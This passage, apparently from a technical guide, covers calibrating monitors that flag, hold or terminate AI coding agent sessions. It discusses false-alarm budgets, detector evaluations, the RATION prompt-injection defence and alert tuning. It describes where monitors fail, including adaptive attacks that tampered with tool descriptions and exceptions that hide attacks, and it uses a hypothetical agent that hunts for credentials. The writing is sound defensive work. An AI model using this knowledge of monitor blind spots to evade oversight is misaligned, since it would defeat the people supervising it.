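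The result also depends on what the detector counts. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, applies a false-positive figure of 0.37% to a network that receives about 120 million packets an hour. That makes 443,000 false alarms an hour, which would require nearly 37,000 analysts on duty at once if each handled 12 alarms an hour. No organisation would review packets one by one, so the calculation is mainly an argument against measuring errors per packet. Erbacher also found that researchers define "false alarm rate" in contradictory ways, with a few using it to mean the share of attacks missed, so an auditor should ask for the raw counts.

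### Three, four or five flags

In the coding example, one session in 100,000 is harmful. The monitor flags 20% of actions in a harmful session and 2% of actions in a harmless one. The next table shows how many 20-action sessions reach each number of flags.

| Flags | Harmless sessions that reach it | Harmful sessions that reach it | Harmless, per million sessions | Harmful, per million sessions | Precision |
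|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.71% | 79% | 7,069 | 7.9 | 0.1% |
| 4 or more | 0.06% | 59% | 600 | 5.9 | 1% |
| 5 or more | 0.004% | 37% | 39 | 3.7 | 9% |

A monitor that ends sessions at the fifth flag would stop about 39 harmless sessions and 4 harmful ones in a million. With the example's costs, this is the right rule even though most of the sessions it ends are harmless. Ending the harmless sessions would cost about $15,000, at $400 each, while ending the harmful ones would prevent $185,000 of damage. Restricting all of these sessions instead would cost the harmless ones only $1,500, but the harmful ones would still do $37,000 of damage.

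Lowering the termination threshold from five flags to four would be a mistake, even though the four-flag rule would prevent $294,000 of damage and cost $240,000 in wrongly terminated sessions. Most of that benefit comes from sessions with five or more flags, which the five-flag rule already ends. The sessions with exactly four flags include 561 harmless ones and 2.2 harmful ones, so ending them costs $224,000 and prevents only $109,000 of damage. Restricting them instead costs $22,000 and prevents $87,000. A designer should therefore judge each threshold by the sessions it adds, and compare termination with the next milder response as well as with doing nothing.

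These sums assume that all the damage is still to come, so they fail if the agent publishes the token at its third flag.

The base rate is usually a guess, and a tenfold error in it shifts the termination threshold by roughly one flag, because each extra flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 12. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor should terminate a session at four flags. If only one in a million is harmful, it should restrict a session with five flags but not terminate it.

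Session length matters even more for a plain count of flags. A harmless session of 200 actions has a 37% chance of reaching five flags, so a five-flag rule that works well for short tasks would trigger on too many harmless long ones. The designer needs either a score that subtracts the expected number of flags, such as a CUSUM, or a separate threshold for each range of session lengths.

### What published accuracy figures leave out

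Developers often summarise a detector's accuracy by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless session. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) show in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that AUROC provides little information when attacks are rare. They audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

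Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on tool-call records from two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic sessions in five fields, including email and banking. The researchers took 2,294 AgentDojo sessions in which an attack had succeeded and 392 without an attack. The detectors scored each session after it ended, so the tests measured auditing, not prevention. For the detectors they trained, the researchers set the threshold at the score that caught 80% of the training attacks.

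One detector, a simple statistical model that used tool names and features such as session length, had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift. It caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. At the same attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all deliberately difficult cases. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator describes the harmless sessions.

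Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. One that read the full text had an AUROC of 0.996 on AgentDojo when trained on that benchmark, but 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift. It had apparently learned how each benchmark was written. In AgentDrift's training data, for instance, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless sessions and 5% of attacked ones.

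AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did transfer. It shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. It still flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions, which gives a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 it flagged only 3.8% and the precision rose to 0.320, but on AgentDrift the same combination flagged 31% of harmless sessions and its precision was 0.054. (Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have made the results there too favourable.)

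Such a monitor can be useful despite its low precision. At the coding example's base rate of 1 in 100,000, the AgentDojo figures with Claude would mean about 4,300 false alarms for every true one. But an alarm would still raise the probability of harm to 0.023%, enough to justify a $2 hold when $50,000 is at stake. With Llama, an alarm would raise it only to 0.005%, and the monitor should just log the session.

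### Calibrating on harmless sessions

A team should set its thresholds using its own traffic, because error rates vary so much between settings. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect complete harmless sessions from the real deployment, with the agent, tools and monitor that will be in use. Run the monitor in logging mode, since otherwise its interventions will cut some sessions short. Set aside part of the collection for testing.
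2. Fix a false-stop budget. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a day and can tolerate one false kill a day has a budget of 1 in 10,000 sessions.
3. Replay each session through the monitor and record the highest score it reached at any point.
4. Sort these highest scores and choose the quantile that matches the budget. For 1 in 10,000, this is the score that only one harmless session in 10,000 exceeds.
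5. Apply the threshold once to the held-out sessions and count the false stops.

The third step uses the highest score because the monitor acts as soon as the score crosses the threshold, even if the score later falls. *E-valuator* relies on the same fact to set thresholds for agents whose sessions vary in length. A threshold taken from the scores of individual actions would be much too low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate at each check becomes 40% over ten independent checks.

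This step is needed even if a monitor's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Calibration means that 5% of the sessions rated at 5% are harmful, but it does not determine how many harmless sessions will exceed 5% at some point.

Harmless sessions are easy to find when harm is rare. At the example's base rate, 30,000 unsorted sessions would contain 0.3 harmful ones on average. But a harmful session would probably have one of the highest scores and could push the threshold up. A reviewer should therefore read the highest-scoring sessions before setting the quantile, and remove only the harmful ones. Deleting harmless sessions because they look suspicious would make the false-stop rate seem lower than it is.

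Harmless traffic gives no information about missed attacks. The team needs a separate set of harmful sessions to estimate those. A threshold that meets the team's false-stop budget may catch almost no attacks.

### How many sessions the calibration needs

If the true false-stop rate is r, the chance of seeing no false stops in n independent sessions is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

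n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

If a team sees no false stops in n sessions, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Harsher responses need lower limits on false triggers, and a team needs more sessions to show that it meets a lower limit. The limits below are invented, but in the coding example they lead to the same thresholds as the cost calculation.

| Response | False-stop budget | Harmless sessions needed, with no false stops | Flags needed to meet the budget |
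|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 |
| Restrict | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 |
| Terminate | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 |

A small team that runs 50 sessions a day could check the hold threshold in six days, but checking the termination threshold would take 20 months. Until then, the team has no statistical basis for automatic termination at that rate and should rely on holds and on fixed rules for the most serious actions.

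Even 30,000 sessions will often be too few. The five-flag rule has a true false-stop rate of 0.004%, well within the budget, but it has a 69% chance of at least one false stop in 30,000 sessions, which would fail the test. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a test needs about 47,000 sessions if there is one false stop and 63,000 if there are two. The team should choose the size of the test in advance, because a test that it can extend after each failure will pass too easily.

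The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent. Suppose 50 developers contribute 600 sessions each, and results from the same developer have a correlation of 0.01. The usual correction for grouped data divides the total by 1 + 599 × 0.01, so the 30,000 sessions are equivalent to about 4,300 independent ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which calibrates limits for individual parts of a tool call, similarly warns against counting several related parts of one session as separate examples.

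Gao applied the sample-size rule to an agent that used business software through a web browser. The calibration set had only 23 independent harmless task templates, while a 5% false-positive budget requires 59 and a 10% budget requires 29. Gao's procedure therefore returned an abstention instead of a threshold. This is the right result to report, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-positive rate of zero and would otherwise appear to meet the budget.

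### Average, per-session and always-valid guarantees

Engineers can express a false-alarm limit in several ways, and a vendor's "guarantee" may promise less than a buyer assumes.

Average run length, a measure from quality control, is the average number of actions before the monitor raises an alarm. It should be long during harmless work and short once something has gone wrong. The measure suits an agent that runs for weeks without a clear end. If false alarms arrive at a steady rate and the average run is A actions, a harmless session of T actions has a false-alarm probability of about T/A. Limiting false alarms to 1 in 10,000 harmless sessions therefore requires an average run of about 200,000 actions for 20-action sessions and two million for 200-action sessions. A long average does not rule out early alarms, because at a steady rate about one run in ten ends before a tenth of the average.

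Conformal risk control limits the expected error on the next session. The method, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, is simple for false stops. If k of the n harmless calibration sessions cross a threshold, the designer may use it as long as

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the budget. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next session as if it were a false stop. For a budget of 1 in 10,000, 9,999 sessions with no false stops are enough, a third of the number in the table above.

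The smaller sample gives a weaker guarantee, because the limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets a team might collect. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that exceeds the budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the method on software that outlines growths in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth it missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many divisions went over 10%. An average guarantee is good enough for a hold, but a team should want the 95% confidence that the larger sample provides before it terminates sessions automatically.

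Conformal risk control requires the calibration sessions and future sessions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also requires that the error never increase as the threshold rises. False stops meet this second condition because raising the threshold never creates one, but total expected loss does not, because a higher threshold also increases missed harm. A designer can therefore use the method to enforce a budget for false stops, but cannot apply it directly to find the threshold with the lowest expected loss.

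An always-valid test, such as one based on a running product of likelihood ratios, limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole session, whether it has 20 actions or 2,000. The simple Bayesian score in the coding example already has this property, if its flag rates are right. Termination becomes the best response at a probability of 3.5%, which requires a combined likelihood ratio of 3,600. At most 1 in 3,600 harmless sessions will ever reach that ratio.

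The version of the test in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) requires the chance of a bad event in normal operation to stay below a fixed ceiling, whatever has already happened. In the coding example, the ceiling is a 2% chance of a flag. Flags that share a cause break the guarantee unless the monitor groups them first, because after one flag the chance of another can exceed 2%.

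*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that any single learned model is almost certainly a little wrong, so an alarm that observations don't match one model of harmless behaviour is uninformative. It proposes raising an alarm only when the observations match none of a collection of plausible models.

The evidence is mixed on whether sequential tests are worth the extra work. In one question-answering test with a 40% false-alarm limit, *E-valuator* flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. A threshold on the raw score, calibrated in the same way, flagged 36% of failed runs and 12% of successful ones. But *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* found that simple calibrated thresholds were competitive with *E-valuator* and raised alarms earlier. It measured delay only in the failures that each method caught, so the comparison may favour a method that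 catches mainly obvious failures. Both studies used limits of 5% or more in most of their tests, far looser than a termination budget. A team with little data should probably start with a simple threshold, which requires less estimation.

### When a calibrated threshold stops working

All these methods assume that future sessions resemble the ones in the calibration set. Gao tested this on AgentDojo with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a harmless case counted as a false alarm if any attempt set off the probe. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold meant to allow false alarms in at most 10% of cases. On the test cases, the main probe raised false alarms in 18.7%, and a version that also read the conversation did so in 20.0%. Gao calculated that if the calibration and test cases had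 come from the same source, the main probe would have had only a 0.17% chance of doing at least this badly.

Another probe had an AUROC of 0.922 in the same test, but at the threshold for a 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases with a successful attack. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and labels the evidence insufficient. That caution is reasonable, but detecting none of 38 still implies a detection rate below about 8%.

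An average false alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for some users. With the 5% budget, a detector that read only the visible record raised false alarms in 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but in 14.3% of those that used the messaging service Slack. If a team has enough data, it should set a separate threshold for each main kind of work. Otherwise, it should at least report the false alarm rate for each kind.

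New tools can sharply raise a detector's false-positive rate. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from their simple detector, its rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold. A more complex detector that read the sequence of calls went from 4.5% to 74%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* reports a similar failure when a threshold fixed under one test condition was used under others, where violations averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case.

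Xie expects such changes in deployed systems because users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back into later prompts, and developers update the model. Xie advises monitoring the scores for a lasting shift, then suspending the old guarantees and rebuilding them when one appears. For an agent monitor, a new model or a new set of tools is reason enough to recalibrate without waiting for a shift. While recalibrating, the team can fall back on holds, which need only a few hundred sessions to check.

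### RATION's limits from past runs

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at the AI company Perplexity, describes a monitor designed to counter prompt injection. The monitor sets its limits from earlier harmless runs of similar tasks. Before a task starts, a language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as the permitted recipient of an email, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a total of three messages. It also assigns the request to a category, such as scheduling or payments.

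Each category has a list of permitted tools and three limits: one on total tool calls, one on calls that change data or contact somebody outside, and one on tokens (the units of text a model processes). RATION sets each limit at the 95th percentile of past runs, or at the highest value seen if there are fewer than 20 runs. During the task, ordinary software without a language model checks every call against the limits.

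RATION blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that is not on the list, and it tells the agent which rule it broke. If a call would exceed a learned limit, RATION holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. It then multiplies that limit by 1.5 so that the same level of activity does not trigger another interruption.

The 95th percentile suits this mild response but would be far too low for termination. About 5% of harmless runs exceed each limit, so between 5% and 15% exceed at least one of the three. If each wrongful termination costs $400, terminating at these limits would cost an average of $20 to $60 per harmless run. The false-positive rate is higher when there is little data. With exactly 20 past runs in a category, the 95th percentile is the second-highest value, and the next harmless run has a 9.5% chance of exceeding it.

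Raising the limit after each intervention is the opposite of graduated sanctions, because an agent that keeps going is allowed more calls. A limit of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, then 67, and an agent that made 1,000 calls would face only ten interventions. Du and colleagues suggest that an interactive system could refer violations to the user. A designer could also count the interventions and alert a person after the second or third.

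They tested RATION on four benchmarks, building the limits from runs of other tasks in the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with RATION | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
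| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

On DTap, the hardest of the four, a rival method that limited the agent's choice of tools cut successful attacks further than RATION did, to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack. RATION's combination of security and usefulness is clearly better for most purposes.

The learned limits account for little of the improvement. Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time in tests on AgentDyn and on the telecommunications tasks in DTap.

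| Controls in use | Successful attacks, DTap telecommunications | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Explicit limits on totals as well | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| List of permitted tools as well | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Learned limits as well | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from using the user's request. The learned limits made no difference to attacks on the telecommunications tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. That drop is about four tasks and could easily be due to chance. The choice of percentile mattered little, since using the 80th percentile or the maximum instead changed the rate of successful attacks by less than half a percentage point.

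RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In one set of tests, the user named a web address that did not exist. Without protection, the agent responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses the user had not mentioned. The best alternative reduced this to 25.0%. RATION reduced it to zero, and the agent still completed every task that had no error. The unsafe behavior resembles that of the coding agent that searches for other credentials after a failed login, though the tests covered only two kinds of error.

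On the telecommunications tasks, two automated methods that adapted their attacks to RATION by trial and error raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 12.0% and 15.7%. Most of these attacks tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the success rate of both methods to 1.2%.

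## Tuning noisy alerts and rationing human review

Every threshold that leads to a hold creates work for a person. In the coding example, 0.71% of harmless sessions reach three flags, the point at which the monitor should start holding suspicious actions. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a day would have about 71 a day waiting for a reviewer, and nearly all of those agents would be doing what their users asked. Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have had this problem for decades. They tune their detectors to raise fewer alerts, then decide which of the rest a person should read.

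Surveys of security operations teams give very different figures for daily alerts. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of roughly 100 among 250 respondents, but a mean close to 1,000 because the largest organisations have so many. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey in which the average organisation had seven people to handle 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. That is about 230 investigations per person per day, or two minutes each in an eight-hour shift. Analysts in a user study for *SherAgent* (2026) needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert, so many of the investigations in the TechSpective survey must have been cursory or automated.

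Security vendors commissioned both surveys and benefit from reporting large numbers. Still, unread alerts seem to matter. According to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), 60% of respondents in Kohgadai's survey said an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident.

### How intrusion-detection teams tune alerts

Suricata is a free program that compares network traffic with a list of rules and raises an alert or blocks the traffic when a rule matches. Its *Thresholding Keywords* describes several ways to reduce the number of alerts. With a count threshold, the program alerts only after repeated matches from one source, such as ten emails from one server within a minute. A rate limit caps the alerts, for instance at one every three minutes for each computer using an outdated browser. With the backoff setting, Suricata can alert on the 1st,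 10th, 100th and 1,000th match in a connection, and so on. If an agent deleted 48,000 files one at a time, a monitor with this setting would send the reviewer five alerts.

These settings limit alerts but not blocking. Suricata drops every packet that matches a drop rule, even when it doesn't send an alert. Agent monitors need the same separation, so that capping messages to the reviewer doesn't also cap the number of blocked actions.

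A suppression list stops a rule from sending alerts about particular computers. A company's own vulnerability scanner, for example, probes machines much as an attacker would, and analysts may not want an alert each time it runs. Suricata's *Global-Thresholds* explains that a suppressed rule can still mark a connection for other rules. An agent monitor can similarly keep a suppressed flag in the session's record without alerting anyone.

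A count can also trigger a stronger response. One Suricata rule raises an alert for each new connection to a server over SSH, a standard protocol for remote login. If one address makes ten connections within a minute, a second setting drops its connections for five minutes. The table shows an invented version of this rule for a coding agent.

| Setting | Suricata's SSH rule | Agent monitor's rule |
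|---|---|---|
| Event to count | A new connection to the SSH server | An attempt to read a credential that the task does not call for |
| Whose events to add together | Those of one IP address | Those of one session, including its subagents |
| Count | 10 | 3 |
| Window | 60 seconds | 20 actions |
| New response | Drop the connections | Deny further credential reads and alert a reviewer |
| Duration | 300 seconds | Until the reviewer lifts it |

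The agent rule includes subagents because separate counts would give each new subagent a fresh allowance. Its window is measured in actions so that idle time does not clear the count. Suricata lifts its block after five minutes, but five quiet minutes are weak evidence that an agent has stopped looking for tokens, so a reviewer decides whether to lift the agent's block. The count of three is a starting point that the team should check against its own harmless sessions.

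Teams also merge duplicates, so that 40 flags for the same rule and file become one alert with a count of 40. Correlation connects different alerts about the same computer or user. Practitioners surveyed by the training organisation SANS (2026) complained of too many unconnected alerts.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a form of correlation on eight sets of alerts from one company and four test networks. Their score for an alert rises with the severity and rarity of the rule, the number of nearby alerts about the same computer or user, and the number of different rules involved. It falls if the alerts recur at regular intervals. The best combinations ranked a true alert above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone.

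Counting how many different rules an agent triggers helps because a misconfigured program usually triggers the same one or two repeatedly, while a multi-step attack is more likely to trigger several. An agent that reads a token, compresses a folder and contacts an unknown website deserves more attention than one that triggers the same file warning three times.

Uetz and colleagues recommend that analysts read alerts in order of risk until their time runs out, because a fixed threshold usually gives them too many or too few. This works well for reviewing finished sessions but badly for holds, since an agent with a low-ranked hold might never get an answer.

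### Finding the cause of repeated alerts

Filtering out an alert doesn't fix its cause. Klaus Julisch, a researcher at IBM, studied intrusion detectors that triggered thousands of alarms a day. In *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency*, Julisch argued that teams should find and fix the root causes of alarms, and developed a way to group alarms that probably have the same cause.

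The method describes each alarm by attributes such as its type, source, target and time. An attribute's values can be broadened in steps, for example from a particular Saturday to "weekend" to "any day". The method checks whether any description covers a minimum number of alarms. If none does, it picks an attribute whose most common value covers too few alarms, replaces that attribute's value with the next broader one in every alarm, and checks again.

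Suppose an agent monitor raises 600 flags for credential searches in a month, and the minimum group size is 200. No two flags have the same file and time, but after a few rounds the software groups 240 of them under the description "token files in the billing project, on weekday nights". An engineer finds that a nightly test job has no token of its own, so the agent looks for one whenever its login fails. Giving the job a suitable token ends the alerts by stopping the searches, which would continue if the engineer only suppressed the flag.

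Dacier and Julisch (2003), in *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms*, grouped a month of alarms from a commercial detector. The 13 largest groups covered 95% of the 156,380 alarms, leaving about 260 a day outside them. Once a team understands what caused a group of alarms, it can correct a configuration, repair a compromised machine, block an attacker or filter out alarms that are probably harmless.

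The figures come from one network. A group of alarms is only a clue to a cause, which a person still has to find. The method also misses stealthy attacks that trigger fewer alarms than the minimum, so the groups are not a complete list of problems. Dacier and Julisch accept this because they aim to clear away the common causes and make the remaining alarms easier to search.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) helps explain why so many alarms have ordinary causes. The researchers surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven operations centres. One lead analyst estimated that 99% of the centre's alarms were false but said the team still had to look at them. The interviews showed that most alarms described as false were what one participant called benign triggers. Unlike in a real false alarm, the activity had happened and matched the detector's rule,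 but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it.

Reviewers should record a monitor's errors separately from its accurate alerts about permitted behavior, because the two need different remedies. If the monitor mistakes a local copy for an upload, the developers should correct the monitor. If it flags a token that two projects share on purpose, it is right about what the agent did but lacks a fact about the company. One interviewee's team investigated a flood of unfamiliar traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anybody. People who review agent alerts will have the same trouble if developers add tools or change permissions without telling them.

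The sample was small, mostly British and not random, and an earlier study found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that such contradictions arise partly because the term "false positive" is vague, which is plausible if some analysts count benign triggers as false positives and others don't.

### How tuning can hide attacks

Exceptions accumulate because each one removes an annoyance immediately, while the risk it adds is hard to see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points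 every five weeks. Anthropic's monitor ignores the broadest of these rules.

Even narrow exceptions can hide many harmful sessions if a team has enough of them. For example, 40 independent exceptions that each hid 2% of harmful sessions would together hide about 55%.

Suppressing a rule can hide attacks that resemble the harmless activity triggering it. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a retailer that sold furniture called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack in which somebody enters database commands into a web form, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a database table. The team could not switch off the rule without missing real attacks. Exempting only the product-name field on the order page would be safer.

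The coding example has a similar weakness. If a team suppresses credential-search flags for a repository because its setup script reads environment variables, the monitor also loses the first warning that an agent is looking for somebody else's token. Removing one of a session's five flags lowers the estimated probability of harm from 4.5% to 0.4%, so the monitor would restrict a session that it should terminate.

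People can suppress alerts informally by ignoring them. Before a major theft of card data from the retailer Target in 2013, the company's new detection tool found the malware and raised an alarm. Staff in Bangalore escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that feature. Alahmadi and colleagues say disabling such features is common, because teams that see many false alarms do not trust software to act on alarms by itself.

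Training a monitor on analysts' past dismissals can make their mistakes permanent. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system called AACT that imitates analysts' earlier actions, closing alerts that look benign and escalating critical ones. Evaluations of such systems report substantial savings and few missed attacks. But if an evaluation also treats those past decisions as correct, an attack that analysts wrongly dismissed will count as a correct dismissal. Once the system closes similar alerts by itself, nobody reviews them or adds a label that would correct the mistake.

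Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, give a further reason to distrust these labels. They asked 12 analysts at a European security operations centre to judge six cases drawn from its real alarms. The analysts decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. The study is small, but it shows how an analyst who correctly dismisses an alarm may still misunderstand its cause and then write an exception that suppresses the wrong thing.

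Every exception to an alert rule should have a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date, perhaps 90 days away. The owner should know the work well enough to tell when the reason no longer applies. Before approving an exception, the team can replay known harmful sessions to see which alerts it would have hidden. A change to the agent's model, tools or permissions should end the exception early.

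Reviewers should also read a sample of suppressed alerts, taking a few from each exception so that the noisiest one doesn't fill the sample. This will seldom uncover an attack, because few sessions are harmful. A clean sample of 300 alerts shows only that the harmful share is probably below 1%. Sampling is better at finding exceptions that have become too broad, such as one written for a setup script that now also covers commands the agent wrote. Teams that train a monitor on past review decisions should have a second person label some cases without seeing the original verdict.

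### Matching alerts to reviewers

In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) calculate analysts' workload by multiplying the number of alerts at each severity by the share that needs a person and the time each takes, then adding the results. In the coding example, 71 holds at four minutes each take 284 minutes a day. If one reviewer has six hours a day for this work, and all the sessions run during those hours, the holds take up 79% of that time.

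The remaining 21% is not spare. Holds arrive at irregular times and some take longer than others, so a queue forms even when the reviewer could handle the total. Under the simplest queueing model, in which holds arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = m × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where m is the average review time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that holds take up. The table uses a four-minute review, so the most one person can handle is 15 an hour.

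| Holds per hour | Share of the reviewer's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 13.5 | 90% | 36 minutes |
| 14.25 | 95% | 76 minutes |
| 15 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

When a single reviewer is busy 79% of the time, the average wait is 15 minutes. A second reviewer working from the same queue would cut it to under a minute, so keeping reviewers busy all day means long delays for agents.

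Review time also affects whether a hold is worthwhile. At $100 an hour, the earlier price of $2 covers just over a minute of review. A four-minute review costs $6.67, still low enough to justify a hold at three flags if the reviewer stops half the harm. A five-minute review would be slightly too expensive, even before counting the agent's delay.

Surges in alerts are more dangerous than the average load. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes the most serious operational failures to sudden bursts of alerts that overwhelm analysts. An agent monitor could produce such a burst after a model update. If the share of harmless actions it flagged rose from 2% to 4%, holds would rise from 71 to about 440 a day, nearly five times what one reviewer can handle.

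The team should decide in advance what happens when the review queue is full. The monitor could reserve the remaining review time for irreversible actions, deny other risky actions with a reason, and only log low-stakes ones. It should never approve an action just because no reviewer has responded, since an attacker could then get an action approved by flooding the queue.

A second AI model could also handle some of the holds, but this saves time only if people don't have to repeat its work. When Casoria and colleagues simulated the use of language models in security operations, most set-ups lost money. Profit depended mainly on how much the model could do without human checks, provided it was accurate enough to trust.

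### What an agent may do while it waits

A hold should stop the questionable action and anything that depends on it, but the agent can often do other work. While a reviewer considers whether to let the coding agent upload the debugging notes, the agent could keep editing the deployment script and run tests that need no network access. It should not use the token it found or ask a subagent to send the notes. If the suspicion concerns the whole session, the monitor should pause everything except perhaps reading files the agent already had permission to see.

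If the agent keeps working while an upload is on hold, it may change the notes after the reviewer has read them. The control software should therefore save a copy when the hold begins, show that copy to the reviewer, and upload exactly that copy if the reviewer approves. Before running an approved database command, it should check that the target is still in the state the reviewer saw.

A hold also needs a time limit, or the agent may wait all night for permission to upload a text file. If nobody responds within, say, 30 minutes, the monitor can deny the action and tell the agent to finish what it can and report the missing step.

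### How well people review actions

Holds are useful only if people can recognise a harmful action, and Anthropic's evidence suggests they often can't. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers refused just six commands that the monitor allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate only to 89.6%.

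Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate did not change. This fits the idea that approval becomes a habit, though testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but it probably overstates how badly people review actions in general. Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a dangerous command could not damage their own projects, and they knew somebody was evaluating them. The published comparison also omits how many harmless commands each side refused, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Trained reviewers who see only flagged actions might be more careful than users who face constant routine prompts.

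The results still matter for the coding example, which assumed that a hold prevents half the harm. If a hold prevents only 13.6%, the range of probabilities in which it is the best response shrinks from 0.008–0.25% to 0.03–0.11%. If it prevents 5%, the range almost disappears, and the monitor should go nearly straight from logging to restriction. A team can measure its own reviewers by occasionally inserting harmless imitations of dangerous requests and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

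Asking for approval less often may help. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans. Some of the plan rejections surely reflect users' preferences rather than safety concerns, but a person who reads one plan is at least making a decision about the task. The monitor can then check each action against the approved plan and ask again only when the agent departs from it.

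OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows how small the human workload can be. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a language model reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months, reading the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate each one properly. Many of these alerts came from tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest severity. If there were 20 million sessions and they reached three flags at the same rate as in the coding example, holding each one that did would have produced more than 900 holds a day.

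The two workloads differ partly because OpenAI's monitor reviews sessions within 30 minutes after they end, so agents don't have to wait for a review. OpenAI says faster reviews could eventually allow checks before actions run.

So few alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehave, that the monitor misses a lot, or both. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, which could still mean thousands of sessions.

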